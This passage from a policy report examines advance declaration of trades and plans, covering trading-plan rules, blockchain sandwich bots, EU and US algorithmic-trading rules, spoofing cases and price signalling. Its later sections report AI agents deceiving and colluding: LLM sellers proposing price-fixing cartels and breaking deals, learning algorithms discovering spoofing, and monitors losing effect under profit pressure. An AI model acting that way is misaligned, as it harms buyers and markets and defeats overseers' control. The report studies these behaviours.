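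In June 2024, a jury convicted Terren Peizer, the former chairman of the healthcare company Ontrak, of fraud and insider trading. Prosecutors said he adopted two trading plans in 2021 after learning that Ontrak might lose its largest customer, began selling on the next trading day each time, and avoided more than $12.5 million in losses. Plans like these would offer no defence under the amended rule, which requires a 90-day wait so that most of what an executive knows when adopting a plan will be public or out of date before trading begins.

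The waiting period does not remove the option in the table, however, because the executive there gains only from news that arrives after she adopts the plan, and she can still cancel when it arrives. Quarterly reporting makes repeated cancellations easier to spot, and the amended rule requires insiders to act in good faith throughout the plan, not just when they adopt it. Delaying cancellations as well would be a more direct solution. If a cancellation took effect only after 90 days, an executive would usually have to decide before she knew the news.

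Members of Congress currently have up to 45 days to report their share trades. The Stop Insider Trading Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2026, would ban them from buying shares in public companies and require them to give at least seven days' public notice before selling. The bill is closer to Fried's proposal than to Rule 10b5-1, since potential buyers would know about the sale in advance. It would also need a rule on withdrawn notices, because a member who could file a notice every week and withdraw it after a favourable briefing would have the same option as the executive.

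### Bots that read pending transactions

On some public blockchains, traders announce their trades in advance whether they want to or not. On Ethereum, one of the largest, a transaction normally waits in a public queue until someone includes it in the next block, a batch of transactions added about every 12 seconds. Whoever assembles the block decides the order of its transactions, and traders can pay for a better position. Bots search the queue for transactions they can exploit.

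In the simplest case, a bot copies the trade. Suppose a trader notices that a token costs $1.00 on one exchange and $1.05 on another, and submits a transaction with a $5 fee to buy 10,000 tokens and resell them for a profit of $500. A bot submits the same trade with a $100 fee, so it goes first and keeps $400. By the time the original transaction runs, the price gap has closed.

In a sandwich trade, a bot buys just before someone else's purchase and sells just after it. Many blockchain exchanges sell tokens from a pool and set the price by formula, often one that keeps the product of the pool's dollars and tokens constant. Suppose a pool holds $1 million and 1 million tokens, and a user wants to spend $100,000. If no one else traded first, the user would get 90,909 tokens. Because prices can move while the transaction waits, the user agrees to accept up to 5% fewer. The table ignores fees.

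| Step | Trade | Pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bot pays $25,000 for 24,390 tokens | $1,025,000 and 975,610 tokens |
| 2 | User pays $100,000 for 86,721 tokens | $1,125,000 and 888,889 tokens |
| 3 | Bot sells its 24,390 tokens for $30,045 | $1,094,955 and 913,279 tokens |

The bot makes $5,045 and the user gets 4,188 fewer tokens, a loss of 4.6%. The user's tolerance limits the damage. With a tolerance of 1%, the bot could spend only about $5,300 in the first step and would make about $1,100. But a tight tolerance makes the purchase more likely to fail if the price moves for reasons other than an attack.

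Bots exploit announcements here, but Barone and Lillo found almost no front-running on Hyperliquid, which is also a public blockchain. Bessembinder and colleagues' model suggests why. The sandwich bot trades immediately before the user, so its effect on the price has no time to fade. It can also arrange for all three trades to run in sequence or not at all, which removes most of its risk. A Hyperliquid order trades in small pieces over minutes or hours, and anyone who buys ahead of it has to compete with other traders and risks the price falling.

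Traders can in turn fool bots with false declarations. In 2024, US prosecutors charged two brothers with stealing about $25 million from sandwich bots. According to the indictment, the brothers submitted bait transactions, got an early look at the block in which the bots had bought tokens, and altered it so that the bots could not sell at a profit. The trial ended without a verdict in November 2025.

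### Keeping a declaration private or sealed

A trader can avoid the public queue by sending the transaction privately to a firm that assembles blocks. This protects the trader only if the firm neither exploits the information nor passes it on. As a warning, Barone and Lillo cite a study of large stock orders that brokers split up and sent to a few electronic trading firms. Each piece got a better price, but the whole order cost more because the firms quickly worked out that more was coming.

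Encryption reduces the need to trust one firm. The trader submits an encrypted transaction, and a group of independent keyholders decrypts it only after its place in the block is fixed. No single keyholder can read it early, but enough of them acting together could. The trader's address and the time of the transaction may also remain visible and reveal something about the trade.

A commit-reveal scheme needs no keyholders. The trader publishes a sealed declaration and opens it later. For example, the delivery company's agent could seal its plan to draw 40 megawatts like this:

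1. It writes down the plan and adds a long random number.
2. It runs both through a standard function that produces a short code, called a hash. Changing the plan or the number would change the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the plan.
3. It publishes the hash before the deadline.
4. After the vans have charged, it publishes the plan and the random number, and anyone can check that they produce the same hash.

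The random number is essential because, without it, a rival could hash all 57 whole-megawatt figures from 0 to 56 and see which one matched.

The Ethereum Name Service uses this method to sell internet-style names. A buyer publishes a hash of the name, waits at least a minute, and then reveals the name to register it. A bot that first sees the name at that point can't register it before the buyer, because it hasn't already published its own hash.

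Sealing prevents the agent from rewriting its declaration but not from hiding it. If the agent changes its mind, it can refuse to reveal the declaration behind the hash, which gives it the same option as an executive who can cancel a trading plan. It could also seal three plans, for 25, 40 and 55 megawatts, and open only the one that matched what it did. A rule therefore has to allow only one sealed declaration for each period and count an unopened one as a broken commitment. An agent that doesn't open its declaration should also lose a deposit larger than anything it could gain by staying silent.

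A declaration that nobody can read until afterwards supports accountability but is useless for coordination, because NESO can't use a hash to balance the grid. The agent can serve both purposes by sending NESO the full figure, publishing only the hash, and revealing the figure to everyone the next day. Rivals then learn the figure too late to exploit it, and neither the agent nor NESO can quietly change it later.

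### Choosing who hears, and when

Telling a few traders about a large order is probably worse than telling either everyone or no one. In both Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model and Bessembinder and colleagues' model, a trader suffers most when only one other trader knows about the order, and competition between those who know reduces the harm. So if a rule made the fleet agent declare its power purchases to its main suppliers, they could raise their prices before anyone else could compete. Declaring the purchases to a coordinator that doesn't trade is safer, provided it keeps the information from those who do. Telling everyone brings in more competitors, but it can also help rivals collude.

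The agent can also be precise about some things and vague about others. The oil fund announced the day of its trades but not the minute, which gave buyers time to prepare without revealing exactly when to trade ahead. A rule that required the exact second of each purchase would help bots more than honest sellers.

For company insiders and members of Congress, however, advance public notice is meant to reduce what they can earn from secret information, so a price drop before they sell is evidence that the rule works. If an AI agent trades for someone with inside information, declaring the trade privately to a broker or supervisor would protect that person's profit, because the declaration would reduce it only if it reached potential buyers.

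## What must algorithmic traders disclose, and how are false orders punished?

European rules require a firm to tell its regulator that it trades by algorithm, explain its methods when asked, and keep control of its software. Regulators of algorithmic trading mostly don't ask for advance notice of trades. An order is the nearest thing to an advance declaration of a trade, because it shows the market that someone is willing to buy or sell at a stated price. Placing false orders, known as spoofing, is a crime in the United States, where prosecutors have to prove that the trader meant to cancel the order.

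### Telling the regulator how an algorithm trades

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to notify its national regulator and the regulators of the trading venues where it does so as a member. Its national regulator can ask for a description of its strategies, the limits on its systems, its main risk controls and details of its testing. High-frequency firms must also keep a time-ordered record of every order, including those they cancel.

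Market makers, which continuously offer both to buy and to sell, do have to commit in advance. They must sign a binding agreement with the trading venue to quote prices for a specified share of trading hours, outside exceptional circumstances. This is a declaration of policy, like the fleet agent's commitment to charge only below £80 per megawatt-hour. Other traders can expect to find quotes but don't learn the prices beforehand.

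A firm can't escape these rules by having a person approve each order. According to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, trading is algorithmic if software sets any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. Trading isn't algorithmic if software only suggests an investment and the trader carries it out without an algorithm.

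Firms also differ in what they count as one strategy. ESMA warns that some may group many instruments and venues together, while others claim to have thousands of strategies. It defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective and produces observable behaviour, and wants each one to be distinguishable and testable. A rule requiring AI agents to declare their methods would have the same problem. "Minimise charging costs" would cover almost anything the fleet agent did, while declaring a separate strategy for every depot and half hour would be almost the same as listing its actions.

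### Limits on what an algorithm can do

The detailed duties are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6.

| When | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before using an algorithm | Test it away from the live market, have a designated person authorise it, and limit its orders, positions, instruments and venues |
| Before each order leaves | Block prices outside a set range, unusually large orders and excessive messages |
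| During trading | Watch for disorder, with alerts within five seconds, and be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once (the "kill functionality") |
| By the next trading day | Produce alerts about possible manipulation, using a system that can replay past orders |
| Every year | Review its algorithms and controls, and test its systems at twice the peak volumes of the past six months |

A trading firm must be able to trace each order to the algorithm that generated it and the trader, desk or client responsible. Otherwise it might have to cancel all its orders to stop one faulty algorithm. Norton Rose Fulbright's *MiFID II MiFIR series* explains that trading venues also need to identify algorithmic orders, the algorithm used and the person responsible for them.

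The checks before each order resemble an execution gate, except that they don't compare the order with an earlier declaration. An order for 500 shares passes a 1,000-share limit whether the firm wants the shares or is trying to mislead someone. The checks are therefore fast and hard to dispute, but they can only stop orders whose danger is clear without knowing the firm's intent.

Even that can fail, as it did in the Nordic flash crash of 2 May 2022. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the day, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Stockholm's main share index briefly fell by about 8%. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority later found that the bank had no control that would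 have rejected the whole basket, and that the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it.

ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' controls in 2024 as a follow-up to the crash. ESMA reports that most firms had built them into their trading, but that practices differed and weren't always robust. Its briefing distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader can't override, from soft blocks, which only warn. Firms must have hard blocks, and traders must not be able to get around them by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends requiring a deliberate step to proceed, such as retyping the order.

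RTS 6 allows a firm to submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, if the risk management function verifies it and a designated person authorises it. This is one of the few cases where someone must consider a particular trade before it happens.

*Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets* (2020), an Oxford thesis, argues that the EU regime rests on several misconceptions, including that simple execution algorithms, which carry out a decision someone else has made, are less risky than other algorithms. The Nordic crash supports this criticism, since the algorithm involved was only selling what the trader had given it. The thesis also disputes that algorithms have meaningfully increased the risk of manipulation.

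### When the method keeps changing

MiFID II and RTS 6 don't specifically address AI, but ESMA's non-binding briefing applies the existing duties to it. Firms must retest an algorithm after a material change, and ESMA lists retraining a machine learning component among the changes that should make them consider retesting. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change.

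Suppose a firm retests its algorithm only when an update raises the typical order size by more than 5%. Twelve monthly updates of 4% each would never trigger a test, but would leave orders 60% larger after a year. Comparing each version with the last one tested, instead of the one before it, would trigger a test at the second update. A regulator that holds a description of an AI agent's method needs the same safeguard, because a series of small updates could make an accurate description wrong.

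RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA infers that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. The law firm CMS notes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that many AI tools may not be explainable. If so, a firm might satisfy its regulator with a plausible account that doesn't describe what drives the trades, much as a language model can explain a decision with reasoning it didn't use to reach it.

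The EU's AI Act adds little for now because it doesn't class trading as a high-risk use of AI, but ESMA points out that the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review.

### Why the US gave up on source code

In December 2015, the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), proposed Regulation AT, which would have required automated traders to keep their source code in a repository and open it to inspection under the CFTC's ordinary record-keeping rules. After many objections, the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) softened the proposal. Firms would have to keep their code, records of changes to it and activity logs for five years. The CFTC could see them only with a subpoena or through a "special call", and its commissioners would have to approve either.

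The CFTC wanted the code mainly so that, after a disruption, it could work out what had happened. The campaign group Better Markets supported giving the CFTC access, arguing that regulators couldn't reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone. But several commenters replied that the code wouldn't be enough to explain a trade, because an algorithm's behavior also depends on the prices it receives and the settings its operators choose. The CFTC responded by adding the logs to the proposal. Other commenters doubted that its staff could understand the code at all.

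The fiercest objections concerned property and secrecy. In *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, Giancarlo (2016) pointed out that the CFTC could already obtain code by subpoena, which lets the owner challenge the demand's scope and timing. A special call would remove that chance without being any faster, since both needed a vote. Giancarlo also doubted that the CFTC could keep the code safe. A cyberattack had crashed its servers on the day the code's owners learned that commissioners planned to proceed. If American regulators could demand trading code, foreign governments might also feel free to demand code from American technology companies.

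Firms that rented their software would have been responsible for handing over code that belonged to their suppliers, who had already said they wouldn't release it. Companies whose AI agents run on another company's model would be in the same position.

The CFTC abandoned its proposed Regulation AT by three votes to two in June 2020. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), it rejected compulsory access to code without a subpoena, registration of more trading firms, and detailed rules on risk controls. It instead proposed three broad principles for exchanges. Commissioner Dan Berkovitz, who voted against withdrawal, conceded that parts of Regulation AT "may have been a bridge too far" but thought its efforts to identify and control risks were worth keeping.

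The dispute shows that declaring a method can replace declaring each action for an investigator, but usually not for a coordinator. Suppose an algorithm sells 500 contracts at 14:03. An investigator with the code, the settings and a log of the prices it received can rerun the decision and see what would have changed it. Advance notice of the sale would add little, and it could help others to trade ahead. But NESO needs to know when the fleet agent will charge. It can't balance the grid using a description of how the agent chooses its charging times, unless it also has the agent's data and can run the software.

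### Orders that nobody means to fill

An order declares an intention to trade and is binding until the trader cancels it. A trader who offers 100 contracts at $3.04 must sell them if someone accepts before then. This makes an order more credible than a non-binding statement, because a false order might result in an unwanted trade. But the risk is smaller if the trader's software can cancel within milliseconds.

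American law defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Congress prohibited it in 2010. The first major criminal case was against Michael Coscia, a futures trader who used two specially written programs in 2011. In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, the appeal judge Kenneth Ripple (2017) describes one round of trading in copper. The table gives the prices in dollars per pound.

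| Step | Coscia's small order | His large orders on the other side | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sell 5 contracts at 3.2755, above the market price | Buy at 3.2740, then 3.2745, then 3.2750 | Demand seemed to be rising, and he sold at 3.2755 |
| 2 | Buy 5 contracts at 3.2750 | Sell 184 contracts in total, at 3.2770 and then 3.2765 | Supply seemed plentiful, and he bought at 3.2750 |
| 3 | None | He cancelled the large orders | He kept the difference |

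A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so Coscia made $12.50 on each contract, or $62.50 in all. The round took about two-thirds of a second. He repeated the scheme tens of thousands of times in various markets over about ten weeks and made $1.4 million.

Coscia's large orders worked because other traders, many of them algorithms, used the displayed orders to judge where the price was heading. The large orders were strategic declarations, which Coscia withdrew once they had produced the reaction he wanted, as InterGen did with its notifications of zero output.

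### Why most cancelled orders are lawful

Cancelling an order is usually an honest response to news. Suppose a market maker offers to sell at $10.05 and the price of a closely related contract then jumps. The old offer is now too cheap, so the market maker cancels it and offers $10.10. It may do this hundreds of times for each trade it makes. Without the right to cancel, it would have to protect itself by quoting worse prices to other traders.

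Whether a cancelled order counts as spoofing depends on the trader's intention when placing it. According to the CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), the agency proposed in 2011 that cancelling a good-faith order isn't spoofing, even if the order has been partly filled, and that recklessness isn't enough to establish spoofing. It also said that a single false order can be an offence.

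But almost every trader intends to cancel an order in some circumstances. The law firm Thompson Coburn therefore argued in *Was That Trader Really Spoofing* that the law should cover only an unqualified intention to cancel. Coscia argued that the law was too vague, but the appeal court disagreed. It held, in a passage quoted in Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, that lawful traders cancel because of something that happens after they place an order, whereas spoofers never intend their orders to be filled.

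Coscia's software also waited for certain events, so that distinction has to take into account which events lead to a cancellation, not just whether the trader attached conditions. The software cancelled the large orders after a set time (usually milliseconds), when someone filled part of them, or when his small order had gone through. The second trigger is the most revealing, because a program that withdraws an offer when somebody starts to accept it isn't really offering to trade. A market maker, by contrast, might cancel because the price has moved.

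### Proving what a trader intended

The prosecutors' evidence against Coscia included a comparison of his large and small orders by an official of the Intercontinental Exchange, where he had also used the programs.

| | Large orders | Small orders |
|---|---|---|
| Orders placed | 24,814 | 6,782 |
| Share that led to trades | 0.5% | About 52% |

The official testified that most traders use orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate, and nobody else examined from that period had rates for large and small orders as different as Coscia's. Without that difference, a low success rate might only mean that a trader was unlucky or cautious. Coscia's average displayed order was also about 16 times the size of his average filled order, while the ratio for other traders was between 0.91 and 2.64.

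The program's developer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and that he could use to "pump" the market. Only the large orders had a trigger that cancelled them when they risked being filled. When investigators asked Coscia why, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." His lawyers argued that the orders were real because anyone could have traded with them. The jury convicted him on all counts, and he received a three-year prison sentence, which the appeal court upheld.

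Traders who place orders by hand leave no such program, so prosecutors need other evidence of their intentions. In 2020, a Chicago jury convicted two former Deutsche Bank traders, James Vorley and Cedric Chanu, of wire fraud over deceptive orders for precious metals. The evidence included their chat messages and a former colleague's testimony.

*Anti-Spoofing Enforcement 2018 Year in Review* (2019) notes that the only criminal spoofing trial of 2018, the second ever, ended in an acquittal. The defendant, former UBS trader Andre Flotron, was tried only for conspiracy, so the verdict doesn't show that the jury believed his orders were genuine.

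The Coscia case also suggests why declared methods and records of code changes help investigators. The statistics showed that his large orders almost never traded, and the instructions to the programmer explained why. It would have been much harder to prosecute a trader whose program made the same profit without such instructions.

### When an algorithm learns to spoof

A learning algorithm can discover spoofing without being told to place decoy orders. Suppose it can earn $62.50 more on a small trade by placing a large order on the other side of the market. If the large order fills 0.5% of the time, at a loss of $2,000, the expected loss is $10. Placing the large order then adds $52.50 on average, so an algorithm that repeats whatever earns the most will learn to place it.

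In simulations, trading agents have learned to manipulate markets without being programmed to do so. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), Byrd first placed a trader with hand-written spoofing rules in a simulated market and trained a detector to recognise the pattern. Byrd then replaced that trader with an agent that learned by trial and error and was rewarded only for profit, and this agent discovered spoofing by itself. Mizuta's *Can an AI perform market manipulation at its own discretion?* (2020) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines the most successful strategies. The algorithm also arrived at market manipulation, although its builder had not intended this.

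The experiments show that a profit target can be enough to produce learned spoofing, but not how common it is or will become. Simulated markets are much simpler than real ones, where other traders may learn to ignore decoys.

An intent test works badly when an algorithm learns to place false orders. The firm told the algorithm to make money, the programmer wrote a general learning method, and both may be unaware of the false orders. Even if the firm had ignored an obvious risk, the CFTC's approach requires more than recklessness.

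An investigator may still be able to establish what the orders were for by rerunning the algorithm in a simulated market where other traders can't see its large orders. This test follows from Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, discussed earlier. If the algorithm stops placing the orders, it was probably placing them to influence those traders. A market maker's algorithm would keep quoting, because it earns money when people accept its quotes. The test result would be better evidence than a high cancellation rate, which both algorithms would have. But it would show only what the orders were for, and a criminal court would still have to find a person with a guilty mind.

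One response is to judge orders by their effect. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation already covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. This test can cover an algorithm that nobody told to mislead, but an honest order can have the same effect. For example, a pension fund that offers a million shares and withdraws the offer when its plans change has given the market a false impression of supply. The regulation has a defence for traders who had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice, but how well it protects honest traders depends largely on how broadly courts read it.

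American law already requires different states of mind for different trading offences. The same part of the statute that prohibits spoofing also prohibits "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading in the closing period, when exchanges set official prices. The CFTC also proposed making it an offence to buy above the lowest available offer or sell below the highest available bid, whatever the trader intended. Congress could extend the recklessness standard to spoofing without inventing a new kind of rule, although a civil penalty would be easier to justify than prison for a trader who was only reckless.

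Another response is to punish poor supervision. Mizuta suggests obliging the builders of trading AI to prevent it from manipulating markets. The EU already imposes part of this duty, since firms must ensure that their algorithms don't behave in unintended ways and must monitor all their orders for signs of manipulation. In the United States, the CFTC requires firms registered with it to supervise their trading diligently, but many that trade only their own money don't have to register. Regulation AT would have required some of them to do so.

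Supervision also has limits as a standard. The law professor Yesha Yadav argues in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016) that intent, negligence and strict liability (responsibility regardless of fault) all fit algorithmic trading poorly, partly because even careful firms can't fully predict what their algorithms will do. A duty to run specified tests would be easier to judge than a general duty to be careful.

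Byrd's experiment suggests that such tests could also improve the algorithm. When Byrd used the detector to penalise spoofing during training, the agent gave up the extra profit from spoofing but still made money. But the detector had learned from one known pattern, so a profit-seeking algorithm might find another that the detector misses.

Without a duty to test its algorithm for spoofing, a firm may choose not to, because a positive result would give it the knowledge that prosecutors need to prove. A legal duty to test would require the firm to find out. If it then left the algorithm running, a court could apply the ordinary intent standard to the people who made that decision.

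## What happens when rivals and negotiating partners see each other's plans?

Competitors can use one another's declarations to raise prices together, and a negotiator can use the other side's declarations to take most of the gain from a deal. These harms are often greatest when the declarations are true, unlike spoofing, which depends on false orders.

### How airlines negotiated through a fare database

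In 1992 the US government accused eight airlines of fixing prices by declaring future fares. The airlines jointly owned the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which collected fares from almost every domestic airline and distributed them at least once each weekday. A fare could carry a first ticket date, when the airline planned to start selling it, and a last ticket date, when it planned to stop. Airlines could change or withdraw either date, so these declarations were not binding.

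The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992) describes the alleged negotiations. With invented fares, one might have gone like this:

1. Airline A sells a ticket for $200. It files a $240 fare that will go on sale in two weeks, and sets its $200 fare to end then.
2. Airline B files a $220 fare with the same starting date.
3. A changes its future fare to $220. Airline C has filed nothing, so A and B postpone the date by a week.
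4. C files $220 with the new date. When the date arrives, all three start charging $220.

If A had raised its price to $240 without announcing it first, it would have lost passengers until the others followed. By declaring the increase in advance, A could keep selling at $200 while it found out whether they would follow.

Airlines could also bargain across routes. If airline A discounted a route that mattered to airline B, B could offer a cheap fare on one of A's most profitable routes and set it to expire in a few days. A matching footnote code showed A that the two fares were linked, and A could accept the deal by ending its own discount on the same date. Travel agents saw one route at a time and couldn't see the codes, so these messages were much more useful to rivals than to customers.

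The airlines settled without admitting the allegations, United and USAir first and the other six in 1994. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1994), the second settlement banned agreements on fares for ten years, restricted the sharing of planned fare changes, and stopped ATP from distributing first ticket dates. The six airlines could still publish last ticket dates in some circumstances, according to a later notice in the Federal Register (1994). This distinction makes sense because a last ticket date can tell customers when a sale ends, while a fare that nobody can buy yet is mainly of interest to competitors.

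The ban may not have ended the signalling. Air Freight News reports that Justice Department lawyers raised the problem again when they sued to block JetBlue's merger with Spirit. They alleged that airlines were "flashing", which means posting a price change on the shared system and quickly cancelling it.

### Petrol stations that declare tomorrow's price

Under Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme, petrol stations in Perth have had to send the state government their prices for the next day by 14:00 since January 2001. The government publishes the prices from 14:30, and each station must charge its declared price for 24 hours from 06:00. Because stations declare before they can see each other's prices and can't withdraw a declared price, they can't negotiate the next day's price as the airlines allegedly did.

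Byrne and de Roos (2019) showed in *Learning to Coordinate* that the big retailers learned to coordinate anyway, using 1.6 million prices from 687 stations between 2001 and 2014. Perth's petrol prices move in cycles, jumping suddenly and then falling a little each day. Until 2009 the jumps came on various days of the week. That April, BP, which ran about 22% of the stations, began raising its prices on Wednesdays, and its rivals followed on Thursdays. Caltex and then the other rivals switched to Fridays, which left BP's stations 10–15% more expensive than theirs for two days a week. After four months BP gave up, and the pattern broke down.

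In March 2010, BP went back to leading price increases on Wednesdays, then one week skipped the Wednesday and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday instead. From the following week, Caltex, Coles and Woolworths all raised theirs on Thursdays. BP resumed its Wednesday increases at some stations but occasionally skipped one, apparently to test whether the others would raise prices without it leading. Coles and Woolworths didn't raise prices on the Thursday of the first test but did in later ones, and by August 2012 BP had stopped leading. The firms also settled on daily cuts of exactly 2 cents a litre.

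These two habits left little to coordinate except the size of the Thursday jump. For example, if a station earns 16 cents a litre over the wholesale price on Thursday and then cuts its price by 2 cents a day, its margin falls to 4 cents by the following Wednesday and averages 10 cents over the week. Starting at 20 cents would raise the average to 14.

The average petrol margin in Perth rose from 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards, but margins were also rising elsewhere in Australia. Compared with other cities, Perth's margin rose by 1.00 to 3.49 cents, or 19% to 64%, depending on the period and the weeks included. The University of Sydney's *How unspoken collusion fixed petrol prices* (2017) says the findings do not suggest explicit collusion.

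FuelWatch let each firm check the price at every rival station every day, but it can't be the whole explanation. It had run for eight years before this coordination began, and petrol prices also move in cycles in cities without such a scheme. Under the 24-hour rule, BP couldn't reverse a price rise that day if nobody followed. This made leading a rise expensive, but it also made BP's announced price a much more credible sign of its intentions than a fare that an airline could withdraw.

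Drivers can benefit from the same information. Someone who sees on Wednesday afternoon that prices will rise by 12 cents a litre the next morning can fill a 50-litre tank first and save $6. If enough drivers compare prices, a station that raises its price alone loses more customers, which makes coordination harder. But Byrne and de Roos estimate that only 10–15% of shoppers use the website each day, while the large retailers have a strong incentive to use it constantly.

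The balance is probably worse when only sellers can see the data. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes a study of Melbourne, where six large retailers shared prices through a private platform. Margins rose by about 30% over seven years of coordination.

### What AI sellers do with messages and prices

AI agents that can message one another often use messages to propose higher prices. A forum post, *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, quotes a seller running on OpenAI's o4-mini: "I’ll set ask=79 now. Please set yours at 80 or above". The seller then suggested taking turns. An advance declaration rule might require the first quoted sentence, but here it was also part of a proposal to fix prices.

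Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, directly tested the effect of messages between sellers. Five AI sellers, who valued each lot of metal at $80, traded with five AI buyers, who valued it at $100. The competitive price was $90. In some sessions the sellers could message one another. Some of those sessions also included an AI monitor, pressure from the sellers' chief executive to keep margins high, or both.

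| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and a monitor | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, a monitor and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

When sellers could message each other, they coordinated more and asked for higher prices, but earned less on average. The uncertainty ranges overlap for both price and profit, so the evidence that sellers tried to collude is stronger than the evidence that they succeeded. Failed attempts can still hurt buyers, because each missed trade wastes $20 of possible gains. The monitor seemed to help until the chief executive demanded higher margins. After that, the monitor made almost no difference to the price.

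These sellers used GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025. Newer models have also colluded in simulations. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 business simulations, compared with 4 for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents in Andon Labs' tests.

Agents sometimes break these agreements, just as they often break their announcements in simpler games. In another Andon Labs simulation, AI models ran competing vending machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch article, notes that once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Its proposal was a strategic declaration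 that kept rivals' prices up while it undercut them.

AI sellers can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two agents that could see each other's past prices and were prompted to value long-term profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. This premium fell to 7% when one agent had less data on its rival. The premium also varied with the number of sellers, but not steadily: it was 36% with three sellers and 3% with five.

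Withholding rivals' prices from pricing agents does not reliably prevent high prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents that set a price every period from a full price history could keep prices high, while agents that worked from summaries of their own profits moved towards competitive prices. But the second group also set prices differently and less often, so the information may not explain the whole difference. When an agent that saw the full history competed with one that couldn't see rival prices, the first could set a high price and the second could profit by charging somewhat less, with both prices staying above cost.

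These experiments used free-form messages or past prices. None required agents to declare the next day's prices under a rule like FuelWatch's, so it is uncertain how AI agents would respond to one. However, the airline case suggests that sellers can negotiate with little more than a price and a date.

Telling agents not to collude may help but isn't a dependable safeguard. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to such an instruction. However, *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites an experiment with simulated firms in which a rule against collusion was unreliable when it appeared only in the prompt but worked when it was enforced.

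### Keeping plans away from competitors

Declarations of future prices, output and target customers carry the most risk, because a cartel has to agree on these things. The risk is greater if sellers can revise their declarations before they take effect, and if customers can't see or use them. A drone's flight path reveals much less about prices, although a detailed record of deliveries could show a competitor where the operator's customers are.

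The simplest remedy is for agents to declare their plans only to a recipient that keeps them confidential. NESO can use the fleet agent's 40-megawatt figure to balance the grid without showing it to a rival fleet. But a coordinator that used such figures to recommend prices to competitors might end up organising a cartel itself.

Confidentiality also doesn't make declarations honest. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) analyses competing firms that each know their own demand and report it through a mediator. A firm sells more when its rivals charge more, so it wants to send whatever report will raise their prices. The firm with the lowest demand has the least to gain from this. In the model, firms can communicate anything useful only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average.

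A coordinator can publish totals instead of individual figures, but this hides individual plans only if there are enough contributors. If two fleets will draw 95 megawatts together, the one that plans to draw 40 knows that the other will draw 55. US antitrust guidance from the 1990s treated some price surveys in health care as generally safe if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed, with none accounting for more than 25% of any statistic. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the guidance in 2023, partly out of concern that algorithms could extract more from such data.

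Delaying the publication of prices makes it easier to cheat on a cartel, which is good for customers. Suppose a seller's rivals can learn its real prices only from published records. The seller gains £5,000 a day by undercutting them, until they find out and start a price war that costs it £40,000. If the coordinator publishes prices the next day, the seller gains only £5,000 before the war starts. If the coordinator waits ten days, the seller gains £50,000, which is more than the war costs it, so the agreement is likely to collapse.

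Restricting only one firm's access to information can weaken competition. In the Keppo experiment, restricting one AI seller's data lowered prices, but Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found the opposite among real petrol retailers. After an antitrust settlement, one firm lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices while the others kept theirs, and competition weakened. Byrne and colleagues argue that the firm's ignorance committed it to its own prices, since a retailer can't quickly match a price cut it doesn't know about.

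### What a negotiating limit is worth to the other side

Suppose the delivery company's agent wants to rent a charging yard for a day. The owner's costs are £600, and the owner will name one price that the agent can accept or refuse. The most the agent would pay is equally likely to be anything from £600 to £1,200. If the owner doesn't know this limit, a price of p earns

(p − 600) × (1,200 − p)/600

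on average. This is highest at £900. If the agent has to declare its limit truthfully, the owner can simply charge that amount.

| | Limit secret | Limit declared |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | 50% | 100% |
| Owner's average gain | £150 | £300 |
| Delivery company's average gain | £75 | £0 |
| Total | £225 | £300 |

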